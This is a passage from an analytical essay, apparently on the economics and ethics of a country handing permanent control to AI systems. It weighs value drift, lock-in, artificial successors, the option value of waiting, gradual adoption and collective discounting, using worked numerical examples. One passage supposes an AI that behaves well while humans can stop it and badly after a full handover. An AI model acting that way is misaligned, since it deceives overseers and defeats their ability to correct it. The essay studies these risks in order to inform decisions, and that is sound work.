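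Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, makes a similar reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a recent book that superhuman AI would want strange things and kill everyone to get them. He says that if nobody can predict what a mind will want once it leaves the conditions that formed it, nobody can predict what human descendants will want either. He answers the objection that AI will change faster by saying that the number of events matters more than the number of years. A reader of his earlier post objected that he had passed over the main difference, that everyone dies in the AI scenario. That difference disappears if people survive the handover, so his comparison applies better to disempowerment than to extinction.

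This *value drift* can act like a hazard. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that society's values change so much that people today would see nothing worthwhile in the resulting society, whether or not they hand over control. Someone who judges the future by present values should add 1 percentage point to ρ. With h at 0.1% and δ at zero, the fifty-year handover passes if k is below 73% of b, compared with 5% without value drift.

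That 1% depends on assuming that drift makes the future worthless, which is a much stronger claim than that people will want different things. In a debate recounted by Frank Lantz in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson's opponent, Katja, says she would not mind coming to like different food, but would mind losing the underlying value of having food she likes. As an example of a change that would worry her, she suggests AIs that want only to make a profit. Hanson answers that people already want to make profits. Katja's position seems stronger. Wanting profit among other things is compatible with a good life, and there is far more historical evidence of people changing how they pursue friendship, comfort and status than of people ceasing to want them.

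Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI and control, accepts Hanson's premises for the sake of argument but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if values left alone will drift until the future is worthless, people who care about the future need more control over it and should not be indifferent to losing the control they have. He adds that preventing this drift need not mean fixing today's opinions, because people can allow changes they would endorse on careful reflection. For example, Aristotle defended slavery, but a good enough argument might have persuaded him that he was wrong. If so, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

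Hanson thinks reasoning had little to do with most past changes in values, and he may be right. Nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that large states should follow. But people can still steer changes they did not plan. Parliament limited the hours that children worked in factories, for example, even though nobody had planned the Industrial Revolution.

### Fixing today's values in place

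Anyone who thinks a changed society would be worthless has a reason to hand control to AI systems that would prevent the change. With the 1% drift and h at 0.1%, the future stays worthwhile for 91 years on average. If AI systems had an 80% chance of preserving present values perfectly, the average would be 800 years with the same h.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI would make this technically feasible. Writing preserves only part of what people mean, and every human institution relies on staff with aims of their own. AI systems could store a detailed set of values with digital error correction and keep copies in many places. When a new situation arose, the institution could start a fresh copy that had no chance to drift, brief it and ask for its judgement. It could also ask many copies with slightly different experiences and take a majority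 vote. They think an institution that dominated the world's economy and armed forces could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that developers learn how to give AI systems the goals they intend. If developers do not, AI systems with goals that nobody chose would probably rule instead. Lock-in might also happen without anybody aiming at it. Finnveden and colleagues think human immortality is one condition that could stabilise values by default, because new generations would no longer replace old ones. The longer lives that make a handover attractive could therefore slow moral change even if people kept control.

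The usual objection to locking in values is that today's values are probably wrong in some important way. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill notes that most earlier societies accepted slavery, and he warns against letting any one generation's morality become permanent. Suppose there is a one in five chance that today's values contain an error that halves everyone's wellbeing, and that a society with steering has a 1% chance of correcting it each year. With h at 0.1%, the expected loss for such a society is equivalent to 9 years of ordinary wellbeing. If a handover makes the error permanent, the expected loss rises to 100 years. A fifty-year boom would have to nearly triple yearly wellbeing to make up the difference.

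Societies can also lose good values, because the ability to correct errors also lets them introduce new ones. Finnveden and colleagues point out that liberal democracy may survive in the long run only if people make some things very stable. But their examples of what an institution could preserve include both reverence for a particular religion and a rule that future decisions be made democratically. A lasting rule that decisions be democratic protects later generations' ability to change course. A country worried about its values drifting could therefore entrench its procedures and leave the results open, which requires much less confidence in its own moral views than entrenching those views would.

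### Successors who are not human

Some writers think that AI systems could be the descendants whose values matter. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec called them humanity's "mind children". Hanson takes up the phrase in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), arguing that people must free their artificial descendants to adapt to new worlds and choose what to become. This amounts to arguing that people should decide their own future, even if somebody else could correctly predict what would suit them. Human descendants have at least as strong a claim to that choice as artificial ones, and handing long-run control to AI would deny it to them.

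Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, goes further and argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction. He assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, and that these minds need not inherit human ageing, cruelty or prejudice. They could then live much better lives than people do, on the same land and energy. He also holds that people should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. On these assumptions, the decent thing is to have artificial children instead of human ones. Nobody would be killed or forced to take part, and the last human generations would have their artificial successors for company.

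Shiller's argument is less eccentric than its conclusion. He replies to the suggestion that imperfection makes human lives better by saying that designers could give artificial minds whatever imperfections are worth having. He answers the objection that humans add diversity by saying that a few small communities would be enough for that. He accepts that a sceptic could treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

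In practice, the argument's weakest assumption is that people would know whether the new minds had experiences at all. If artificial lives would be ten times as good as human ones but might contain no experience, replacement raises expected wellbeing whenever the chance of experience is above 10%. Few people would accept extinction on those odds, and even they would have good reason to wait, because people who keep control can create artificial minds, study them and decide later. The argument also doesn't support the consortium's offer, which does not promise that the AI systems would have good lives. Shiller defends his principle partly by comparing it with a rule he thinks almost everyone accepts, that people should not improve their own lives if doing so harms later generations far more. A boom followed by a large permanent loss breaks that rule.

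Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked in 2018 when an AI that did not share human aims might still be a good successor. According to *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI*, he imagined simulating other civilisations to find one that deserved to inherit the world, but concluded that AI that shares human aims is preferable. He also distinguishes whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether it would be good for it to be in charge.

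*Analyzing the Moral Value of Unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many people dismiss futures controlled by unaligned AIs because they picture a machine obsessed with making paperclips. That warning is fair, since AI systems trained on human writing and used in human jobs may have more familiar aims. But systems with familiar aims could still fail to look after people, as humans have in the past.

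In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher gives a different reason to welcome artificial descendants: human lives may mean more if something like them continues afterwards. Creating such beings for this reason does not require giving them permanent control over everyone else.

### Why later approval is weak evidence

Descendants would probably be glad of a handover to AI, but their gladness would not settle whether it was the right decision. As Carlsmith points out, nearly everyone who comes to exist with certain values is pleased that nobody steered history towards people with different ones. Even creatures that wanted as much suffering as possible would be grateful to whoever had let them come into existence.

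Philosophers call preferences *adaptive* when people come to want what they have because they have it. The philosophers Krister Bykvist and Richard Pettigrew have each examined choices, such as whether to marry or have a child, that change the values by which a person will later judge them. A handover could change a whole society's values in the same way. Suppose people raised in each future would rate both futures out of ten as follows.

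| Who is judging | Life after a handover | Life with steering |
|---|---|---|
| People raised after a handover | 8 | 6 |
| People raised with steering | 4 | 7 |

Each group prefers its own future, so whatever the country chooses, its descendants will approve. Choosing the future that its own inhabitants would rate highest favours the handover, by 8 to 7, but the same rule would favour drugging the water supply to make everybody content. Pettigrew's approach to personal choices gives some weight to a person's past, present and possible future values. Under this approach, the handover comes out ahead if the values of people raised after it get more than 60% of the weight. Nobody has shown what the right weight would be, and giving these people a large one would mean justifying the handover by values that it created.

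How strongly approval indicates a good result depends on how likely people would be to approve of a bad one. Suppose a handover is equally likely to go well or badly, and has a 95% chance of majority approval if it goes well. If it has only a 20% chance of majority approval when it goes badly, approval raises the probability that it went well from 50% to 83%. If AI systems shape people's wants so effectively that a bad handover has a 90% chance of majority approval, approval raises that probability only to 51%.

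Adaptation does not always make people's judgements unreliable. People who become disabled often rate their lives more highly than others expect, and they know more about those lives. Today's attachment to self-government may be adaptive too, since schools and politicians in democracies encourage it. But people who govern themselves can listen to the case against self-government and give it up if they are convinced. If people raised after a handover changed their minds, it would make no difference to how they were governed.

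### People who would not otherwise exist

Mogensen noted that, on some views, a policy cannot harm people who owe their existence to it. Parfit described this problem, the *non-identity problem*, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A century or two after a handover to AI, hardly anyone alive would have been born if it had not happened, and those whose lives were worth living could not complain that it had left them worse off. The philosopher Clark Wolf writes in *Intergenerational Justice* that most people accept a strong duty not to seriously disadvantage later people, but that it is hard to say whether those people can be victims of the choices that led to their existence.

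The problem makes no difference to a sum of wellbeing such as W, which counts how well people live, not who they are. Parfit thought that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse, even if they are different people. The problem matters more to anyone who thinks an act can be wrong only if it harms a particular person. But on that view the boom does not benefit later generations either, so the consortium could no longer count their wealth in its favour.

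Even people who hold that view have to count everyone already born. A child aged ten when the country accepts could easily live another seventy years, and so spend two decades living after a fifty-year boom, or four decades after a thirty-year boom.

An act can also wrong people without making them worse off. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child only because a slave-owner will pay them for it. The child's life may be worth living, and the child would not exist without the sale, but the couple still wrong the child. The example shows that if descendants are owed a say in their future, they could have a complaint about losing it, even though they would not exist without the decision to hand over control. It does not show that a handover would be equally wrong, because life after one could be far better than slavery.

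### How drift can shrink or enlarge the loss

The same 1% yearly drift that raised the limit on k to 73% of b makes the handover harder to justify if the wellbeing of changed people counts in full. Suppose the AI systems' goals suit people perfectly at the time of the handover and never change. Without drift, people would lose nothing by giving up control, leaving aside any value control has for its own sake, and any boom would justify the handover. With drift, the goals suit people less and less, and the loss in year t is K(1 − e^(−0.01t)), which approaches K. If this loss begins to count once the fifty-year boom is over, the handover is justified only if K is below 5.4% of b.

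Not knowing what descendants will value is therefore a reason to discount the loss only if their values may change so much that nothing done for them matters, and only if this would happen whatever the country chose. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that the wellbeing of people with such changed values counts should average the weights as before, which gives a limit of about 9% for a constant loss.

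Not knowing how much descendants will mind doesn't reduce the expected loss either. If they are equally likely not to mind or to lose 10% of b each year, the expected loss is 5% of b each year, the same as if the country knew they would lose 5%. But if the country refuses to hand over control and its descendants turn out not to mind, they can still hand it over themselves.

AI systems that kept adjusting to what people wanted could prevent a growing mismatch between what the systems pursue and what descendants value. This would protect people only if the systems did not shape those wants to make them easier to satisfy, and people could not enforce that condition after a handover.

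## The value of waiting before an irreversible handover

Refusing the consortium's offer has a value that accepting lacks, because it keeps the choice open. Economists call this *quasi-option value*, the extra value of not committing yet because people can act on what they learn later. They first worked out the idea for decisions about wild land.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a government could develop now or later but could never restore. Nobody yet knew how the benefits of development would compare with those of preservation. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Both found that a government tends to develop too soon if it replaces the uncertain future benefits with their average. As in the earlier forest example, the government can act on what it learns only if it has waited.

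### A handover now or in thirty years

Suppose a handover has a 70% chance of going well, with a value of +100, and a 30% chance of going badly, with a value of −150. Each value is the total change in wellbeing over the whole future, measured from the date of the handover and relative to never handing over control. The expected value of accepting now is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25. If a country had to choose today between accepting and refusing forever, it should accept.

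If the country waits thirty years and then learns whether the handover would be good, it will accept only a good one. Waiting is therefore worth 70 in year 30, or 70 · e^(−30ρ) today, where ρ is the utility discount rate. Accepting now is worth 25. At a rate of 1.5%, waiting is worth 44.6, much more than accepting now. At 5%, waiting is worth only 15.6, so accepting now is better. The two choices are equal at a rate of ln(70/25)/30, or about 3.4%.

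Only part of the value of waiting comes from learning. If the country learned nothing, it would accept in year 30 anyway and get 25 then. Learning raises that to 70, so the quasi-option value is 45 times the discount factor. In general, if X is the uncertain value of a handover, E means the average over the possibilities, and T is the length of the wait,

quasi-option value = e^(−ρT) · (E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0)).

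The value of being able to choose after new information arrives is never negative, because the decision-maker can still make the choice they would have made without it. This value doesn't depend on risk aversion.

| Utility discount rate ρ | Accept now | Wait 30 years, learn nothing | Wait 30 years, learn the truth | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25 | 24.3 | 67.9 | 43.7 |
| 1.5% | 25 | 15.9 | 44.6 | 28.7 |
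| 3.4% | 25 | 9.0 | 25.2 | 16.2 |
| 5% | 25 | 5.6 | 15.6 | 10.0 |

Waiting can be the worse choice even when quasi-option value is positive. At a 5% discount rate, learning adds 10.0 but the delay subtracts 19.4. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) set out to clear up the confusion between a positive quasi-option value and a reason to wait in *Quasi-Option Value*. They treat quasi-option value as a correction for analysts who work with averages, not as a separate benefit to add to an analysis that already allows for learning.

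The table understates how much patience matters because it keeps +100 and −150 fixed. If the losses come after a boom, as in the consortium's offer, a lower ρ also makes them larger relative to the gains. So a patient country gives up less by waiting and also has more to lose from a mistake.

A fixed thirty-year wait is also crude. Suppose evidence arrives gradually, and a bad handover still looks good after t years with probability e^(−0.05t). Waiting t years is then worth e^(−ρt) · (70 − 45e^(−0.05t)). At a discount rate of 1.5%, the best wait is about 20 years, worth 39.6. At 5%, where waiting thirty years was a mistake, waiting five years is worth 27.2 and still beats accepting at once. The country should accept at once only if the rate is above 9%.

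### Weak evidence and lost chances

Learning is rarely complete. If thirty years of research would expose only some bad handovers, and never raise a false alarm about a good one, the quasi-option value is proportional to the share of bad handovers exposed. At a 1.5% discount rate, waiting is better if the research would expose at least 32% of bad handovers; at 3%, the threshold is 81%.

False alarms make the evidence even less useful. Suppose a report in year 30 is right 80% of the time, whether the handover is good or bad. The country should follow it, and waiting is worth 30.0 at a 1.5% discount rate. But if the report is right only 60% of the time, the country should accept the handover even after an unfavourable report, because a good handover was fairly likely to begin with. The report then has no value because it cannot change the decision.

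If only a full handover would reveal the truth, the country learns nothing by waiting and the quasi-option value is zero. It should then accept now, since 25 today is worth more than 25 later. Fisher and Hanemann agree that the case for some development is stronger when developing is the only way to learn, but they think this situation is the less common one. For example, people find out whether there is oil off California by drilling, but biologists can study the medicinal value of plants without anyone clearing the forest.

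Even when people can learn only by acting, they may learn enough from a small action. Suppose they could learn the truth within ten years by permanently handing over a tenth of the country's powers, for a tenth of the payoff. At a 1.5% discount rate, starting with that tenth is worth 2.5 + 0.9 × 70 × e^(−0.15), or 56.7, more than twice as much as handing over everything at once. This assumes that AI systems with a tenth of the powers behave as they would with all of them. A system that behaved well only while people could still stop it would pass the trial, then behave badly after the full handover.

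The country may also lose the chance to choose. If this could happen in any year and would leave the country with nothing, the yearly chance of loss adds to ρ. With ρ at 1.5%, waiting thirty years is still better unless the total chance of losing the choice is above 44%. If losing it meant an outcome worth −50 in year 30, such as domination by a rival's AI, that threshold would be 26%. These losses count against waiting only if accepting now would prevent them.

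### Why irreversibility cuts both ways

A country that expects to learn more about climate change may want to emit less now, because part of the carbon dioxide it emits stays in the air for thousands of years and could do damage it can't undo. Or it may want to invest less now in pollution controls, because much of that money can't be recovered and the controls might turn out to be unnecessary. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighed these two effects against each other.

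The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a general theory of why firms should delay investments they cannot recover. Fisher (1997) showed in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that their theory is mathematically equivalent to Arrow and Fisher's. The same reasoning can therefore support both protecting a forest and postponing a climate policy.

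Which effect is larger depends on the model. Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, report that in Kolstad's simulations sunk costs reduced investment in cutting emissions, while the permanence of carbon did not increase it. They found a stronger effect from carbon than from sunk costs, partly because they defined irreversibility differently and let emissions affect the chance of catastrophe. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) shows that permanent warming gives early action an option value only if people might later want to undo the warming. A handover meets that condition if people might later want control back, and in the example the chance of that is 30%.

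In 1980, Larry Epstein published a general test of how the prospect of learning should affect a commitment made now. Let J be the highest value a country can expect later, given the share x it has already handed over and its beliefs at that point. If the rate at which J changes with x is a concave function of those beliefs, the prospect of learning is a reason to commit less now, and if it is convex, to commit more. Suppose the country can hand over any share, and later evidence puts the expected value of a full handover at m. The share already handed over brings x · m, and the rest brings (1 − x) · max(m, 0), since the country can still keep it. A slightly larger x therefore changes J at the rate m − max(m, 0), which equals min(m, 0). Having handed over more thus lowers J if m is negative and makes no difference otherwise. This rate is concave, so the prospect of learning is a reason to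 hand over less now.

The test gives a sufficient condition, and many problems don't satisfy it. Narain and Fisher report that Ulph and Ulph found a condition under which permanent carbon justifies lower emissions in a two-period model. With many periods, the condition no longer held, and learning made higher emissions optimal. The simple answer for a handover also assumes that refusing does nothing irreversible, which is untrue if people die whom the AI systems would have saved.

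### Adopting AI gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, after twenty years on average. If a disaster happens, each sector using the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, and suffers yearly damage of one to five times its output. People learn about the risk as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. The planner is risk-neutral and discounts output at 4% a year.

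The best plan starts adoption in the sectors where damage would be smallest, then extends it to the others, slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows along with the technology. In the most dangerous sector, each year brings a net loss (damage minus output) equal to four years of output. If that loss grows at 2.6% and the discount rate is 4%, its present value is 4/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 286 years of output. At 3.8% growth, it is 2,000 years of output. Most of the benefits of such a fast-growing technology also lie in the distant future, so a few years' delay sacrifices little. But if damage is smaller than output, faster growth makes earlier adoption better.

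These timetables use illustrative inputs, and the formula fails if growth permanently exceeds the discount rate. If no sector could ever switch back, as in a handover, full adoption in the slower-growth case would come about ten years later. The order of adoption seems more useful than the dates, and it suggests leaving defence and the regulation of AI in human hands long after AI has taken over safer work. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that firms bearing only part of the damage will adopt too early, sometimes in the wrong order.

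### When people learn by using AI

Joshua Gans thinks the case for delay depends on how people learn about harms. His two-period model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) assumes that harm shows up only in use, and that the chance of detecting a harmful technology equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

Suppose the country in the example receives the payoffs once in each period, without discounting, and the chance of harm is 50%. Full adoption loses 25 on average in the first period, but it reveals whether the technology is harmful. If the country can withdraw, it keeps the technology only if it is good, and gains 50 on average in the second period. This gain exceeds the expected first-period loss, so the country should adopt at once.

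If the country cannot withdraw, the effect of learning depends on how likely it thinks harm is. With a 30% chance of harm, it would adopt fully if it could learn nothing, but the prospect of learning makes it better to start at 78% adoption. With a 42% chance, it would refuse if it could learn nothing, but should start at 46% to learn more. In Gans's model, the prospect of learning can therefore justify faster adoption even when adoption is irreversible, but only for a country that would otherwise have refused.

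He contrasts this with learning in a laboratory, which doesn't require adopting the system and never gives a reason to hurry. He notes that laboratory tests can find a system's direct faults but may miss how a whole society responds to it. This is a fair point about AI, since nobody can recreate an economy run by machines in a test. But the strongest case for rapid use depends on people being able to stop, so it supports reversible delegation and provides little support for a handover.

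Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a regulator that first chooses between releasing a system and testing it in a limited setting, then uses the results to release or withdraw it. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's (2026) *Technology Speed Limits*, people learn both from using a technology and from the passage of time. They propose a cap on how far a company can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. This cap gives the best worst-case result when the regulator does not know what the company has privately learned. Scaling up is irreversible in their model, so going slowly preserves the option to stop later.

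### Piloting early and committing late

A trial can also prepare people to use a technology they may adopt later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three choices for a firm: deploy AI fully now, run a limited pilot, or wait. Deployment earns money at once but ties the firm to a system that benefits from only part of later progress. A pilot costs money and earns nothing directly, but the firm learns how to use later systems.

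Greater uncertainty about future AI raises the value of waiting and of piloting, because a firm can decline to deploy if progress disappoints, but it doesn't change the value of deploying now. In one illustrative case, if the installed system captures a fifth of later progress, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deploying now −0.098. If it captures four-fifths, deploying now is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Faster expected progress can therefore be a reason to postpone full deployment and experiment more in the meantime.

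The model concerns firms, has no strategic rivals and uses invented numbers. Tewari also works for a company that invests in AI. Unlike a firm that loses its investment by deploying too early, a country that hands over control too early cannot start again. Still, the distinction between a pilot and a small deployment is useful. A country that lets AI run one town's budget could learn a great deal if officials there record the system's errors and practise taking over, but it learns little if they forget how to do the job.

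### What a delay costs

At the 2.5% yearly death rate in Bostrom's model, 53% of the people now alive would die during a thirty-year wait. Someone who counted only the interests of people now alive should add 2.5 percentage points to ρ. With no other discounting, waiting would be worth 33.1 in the example, which is still better than accepting now. With δ at 1.5%, it would be worth 21.1, which is worse than accepting now, though a shorter wait might not be. The delays Bostrom finds best are often shorter than thirty years.

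Other dangers also continue during the wait. Suppose deploying advanced AI would end a background extinction hazard h, while safety research reduces the chance x that deployment itself is fatal by a proportion s each year. Waiting another year removes about s · x of the danger from deployment and adds h · (1 − x) from everything else. The best time to deploy is therefore when

x = h/(h + s).

Suppose other dangers pose a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year (h), and the risk from deploying AI (x) falls at a rate of 10% a year. People should then wait until x is about 1%. If x is 10% today, that takes 23 years and raises the overall chance of survival from 90% to about 97%. If h is 1%, they should deploy once x falls to about 9%. A government that fears for its own survival may use a higher h than humanity as a whole should, and so deploy too early. The calculation also assumes that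 deployment removes every other danger. For an irreversible handover, h should include only dangers that reversible delegation to AI could not remove.

This trade-off between safety and exposure appears in a 2021 model by Binder, which Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, extends to pauses in AI development. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control, and counts the danger from AI systems already in use during a pause. A month's pause lowers the total risk if

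m · A > w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the month's hazard from existing systems. Gan's scenario takes its inputs from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe over eighteen months. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a pause is clearly worthwhile. A year's pause then cuts the chance to 40%, or to 15% if the company also moves its research computing into safety work.

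The benefit disappears near the end of the eighteen months, when existing systems are already dangerous and there is little hazard left to prevent. A pause in which nobody learns anything only adds danger. Waiting for better models can help if they make safety research more productive and earlier knowledge goes out of date. With both effects included, the best time to start the pause is about nine months in. Gan counts customers' lost services among the losses from delay, but not the lives that AI might have saved.

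A rival can make waiting look pointless. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hits both sides. Suppose a rival is about to hand control to AI, and the chance of disaster is 30% whoever moves first. If the first mover's expected gain is 70 and each side loses D in a disaster, moving first is worth 70 − 0.3D and letting the rival move first is worth −0.3D. Moving first is better by 70 however large D is. If D is 1,000, for example, moving first is worth −230 and letting the rival move first is worth −300. Tan concludes that a greater danger does not deter the race and makes it more likely that both sides act against their own interests.

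This depends on the rival moving whatever the country does. If each would hold back as long as the other did, both could keep their options. Some of the loss from a handover also falls only on the country that makes it, because giving up control over its own budget and courts hurts it even if its rival keeps its own. In the example, moving first is no longer better once this private loss exceeds 233. Tan proposes changing these payoffs by making developers liable for damage and sharing the winner's gains.

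### If later people would choose badly

Keeping the decision open is worth little if the people who eventually make it will choose badly. People in thirty years may be worse informed or more corrupt than people now, and AI systems may have become better at persuading them, so they might accept a bad handover or refuse a good one.

Suppose later choosers make the right decision with probability c, whether the handover is good or bad. Waiting is then worth (70c − 45(1 − c)) · e^(−30ρ). At ρ = 1.5%, waiting beats accepting now only if c is above 73%. If c is below 39%, waiting is worse than never handing over control, because the unreliable choosers will be in charge and the country cannot ignore them as it could an unreliable report.

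The objection is more serious if people choose badly exactly when the choice matters most. If developers who would profit from a bad handover always had the power to get it approved, later choosers would accept every handover, good or bad, and the quasi-option value would be zero even if those choosers decided everything else well. Similarly, a corrupt government might refuse to give up power just when its people would be better off under AI.

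But people today can be manipulated and corrupted too, and they have less evidence than later people will. The objection justifies accepting a handover now only if it shows that people's judgement will worsen by more than their information improves, not just that later people will make mistakes. Poor judgement during a wait does lasting damage only if it leads to a handover or some other permanent loss. The objection is strongest where AI is already weakening people's judgement. Waiting passively could then be worse than deciding now, though stopping the weakening would be better than either.

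Koh and Sanguanmoo offer some reassurance that later regulators will follow through. When a technology has a finite number of possible scales, their adjustable speed limit is the only policy that both has the best worst-case guarantee and gives a later regulator no reason to abandon it. However, they assume that the later regulator has the same aims as the earlier one, so the result gives no protection against a successor with different aims.

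### What makes the option real

OECD guidance lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn as the conditions for quasi-option value. Tewari, drawing on business strategy research, adds that a real option needs a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime and a meaningful decision at the end.

For a country, the right to act later means that it can still refuse the handover. If it delegates work to AI systems in the meantime, it can reverse this only by keeping staff who can do the work and computers that the systems do not control, so that hospitals and power stations would keep running after it withdrew the systems. For waiting to help, research must also be likely to find the faults that matter, and someone must be able to understand a warning and willing to act on it even when acting is expensive.

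Modest weaknesses in these conditions multiply. Suppose the country has a 90% chance of keeping its choice for thirty years, research would expose 60% of bad handovers, and later governments would heed 80% of the warnings. At ρ = 1.5%, waiting is worth

0.64 × 0.9 × (25 + 45 × 0.6 × 0.8) = 26.7,

barely more than accepting now and far less than the 44.6 it was worth with full information. If governments heeded only 40% of warnings, it would be worth 20.5. If research exposed 90% of bad handovers and governments still heeded 80% of warnings, it would be worth 32.9.

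Waiting can also become more attractive if people delegate useful work to AI in the meantime. If AI systems that people can still overrule bring benefits worth 10 during the thirty years, then with full information waiting beats accepting now at any ρ below 5.1%, compared with 3.4% without those benefits. A country that delegates this way should decide in advance which results would lead it to expand or end the arrangement, and it should switch the systems off from time to time to check that it still can.

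## Who decides, and rules that do not rest on a discount rate

So far we have assumed that the country has a single discount rate and keeps to it. In real countries, people disagree about how much the future counts, and many of the people who would vote on the consortium's offer in thirty years are too young to vote today.

### Citizens with different discount rates

Suppose half the citizens discount wellbeing at 0.1% a year and half at 1.5%, and a government adds up their valuations with equal weight. The group's rate for next year is the average, 0.8%, but it falls to 0.38% for the hundredth year and 0.12% for the three-hundredth. The arithmetic is the same as when the rate is uncertain, although here each person is sure of their own rate.

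Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, found a similar pattern among people who own things separately. If each member has a constant discount rate and becomes more willing to take risks as they get richer, the group behaves as if its rate fell over time. The impatient spend their share early, so the patient own more and more of what remains. Gollier and Zeckhauser conclude that a group whose members have different rates should not use a constant rate for its collective investments, even if each member uses one.

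*Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a review of this research, separates private consumption from common consumption, which everybody shares. Control over a country's direction is shared in the same way. An impatient citizen can spend her own savings without touching her neighbour's, but she cannot sell her share of that control without affecting his.

Two people who consume in common can make inconsistent plans even when each of them is consistent. In an example from *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011), Constantine gives each day's wellbeing 0.5 times the weight of the previous day's, and Patience gives it 0.8 times. They can share 10 units today or 15 tomorrow. Adding their valuations gives 20 for today and 19.5 for tomorrow, so they take the 10. If both options are a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. When the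 day comes, they will take the 10 after all.

Jackson and Yariv proved that if a group's members have different discount rates, any collective ranking that respects their unanimous preferences must either follow one member's wishes or be inconsistent over time. In their laboratory experiment, three quarters of the people choosing for such a group made inconsistent choices that favoured the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

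Voting does not help. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), proves that non-dictatorial voting leads to cycles. The table gives an example with three voters and three plans, each paying out over three periods.

| Weight on each next period | Plan A (73, 25, 100) | Plan B (22, 170, 0) | Plan C (0, 200, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110.5 | 107 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 139.5 | 141 | 140 |
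| 0.9 | 176.5 | 175 | 180 |

With three voters choosing between two options at a time, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The middle voter likes B best, but B loses to A. If B is a handover of control to AI, its supporters can get it adopted by arranging a vote between B and C. After the handover, nobody can hold the vote between A and B, which A would win.

### Planning to keep control, then giving it up

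The same inconsistency could affect the decision on a handover. Suppose the consortium needs thirty years to build its systems. Once they are built, the deal will raise yearly wellbeing by b for fifty years and lower it by k, which is 8% of b, in every year after that. Half the citizens discount at 0.1% and half at 1.5%, as before.

Parliament resolves today to refuse the handover because k is above the limit of 7.4% of b. In year 30, a new parliament, elected by a public with the same mix of views, accepts the same offer because the limit has risen to 8.5%, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. The limit rises because discounting over thirty years had reduced the impatient half's valuation of the deal by 36% and the patient half's by only 3%, while in year 30 both valuations count in full.

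Accepting the handover ends such reversals, because no later parliament can choose again. Consistency has some value, since a country that keeps changing course wastes money on half-finished projects and makes it hard for people to plan. But the handover achieves it by locking in a decision that parliament made when the boom was closest and most tempting. Any parliament voting more than about thirteen years earlier would have opposed the handover.

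Repeated votes also favour the permanent option, because a refusal lasts only until the next vote and acceptance has to pass only once. If each parliament sits for five years and has a 5% chance of accepting, the country has a 36% chance of still having control after a century.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, offer a way out. They point out that Jackson and Yariv assume a group gives its members the same weights at every date. If the weights shift towards patient members over time, the group can respect everybody's views and still keep to its plans. The weight on member i at date t has to be proportional to

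wᵢ · e^(−ρᵢt),

where wᵢ is the member's starting weight. They also note that the laboratory subjects each made one-off choices, so the experiment could not show whether they would have abandoned a plan later.

Their argument for shifting weights uses the example of twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at sixty and split it equally. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her half and Bertha has saved hers. A planner who weighted the twins equally from that point on would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find that unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed spending her money.

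In the handover example, the impatient half would have 40% of the say in year 30 and 20% in year 100, and parliament would keep refusing. But by year 100 the impatient citizens would be different people. They would have had no early spree, yet each would still have less than half the vote of a patient citizen. Millner and Heal accept that successive generations will probably not behave like the twins. In their example of a country with a huge oil field, each generation makes its own decision about how much to extract, and earlier and later generations have no say in it.

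An earlier paper by the same pair, *Discounting Under Disagreement*, suggests a weaker safeguard. A mixed group's plans may be inconsistent over time and still be *renegotiation-proof*, meaning that no later change would suit everybody. In the example, the patient half would object to accepting in year 30. So a rule requiring near-unanimity for a handover would hold the country to its plan where a majority vote would not. But the rule could also let a small minority block a good handover.

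### Impatience in office

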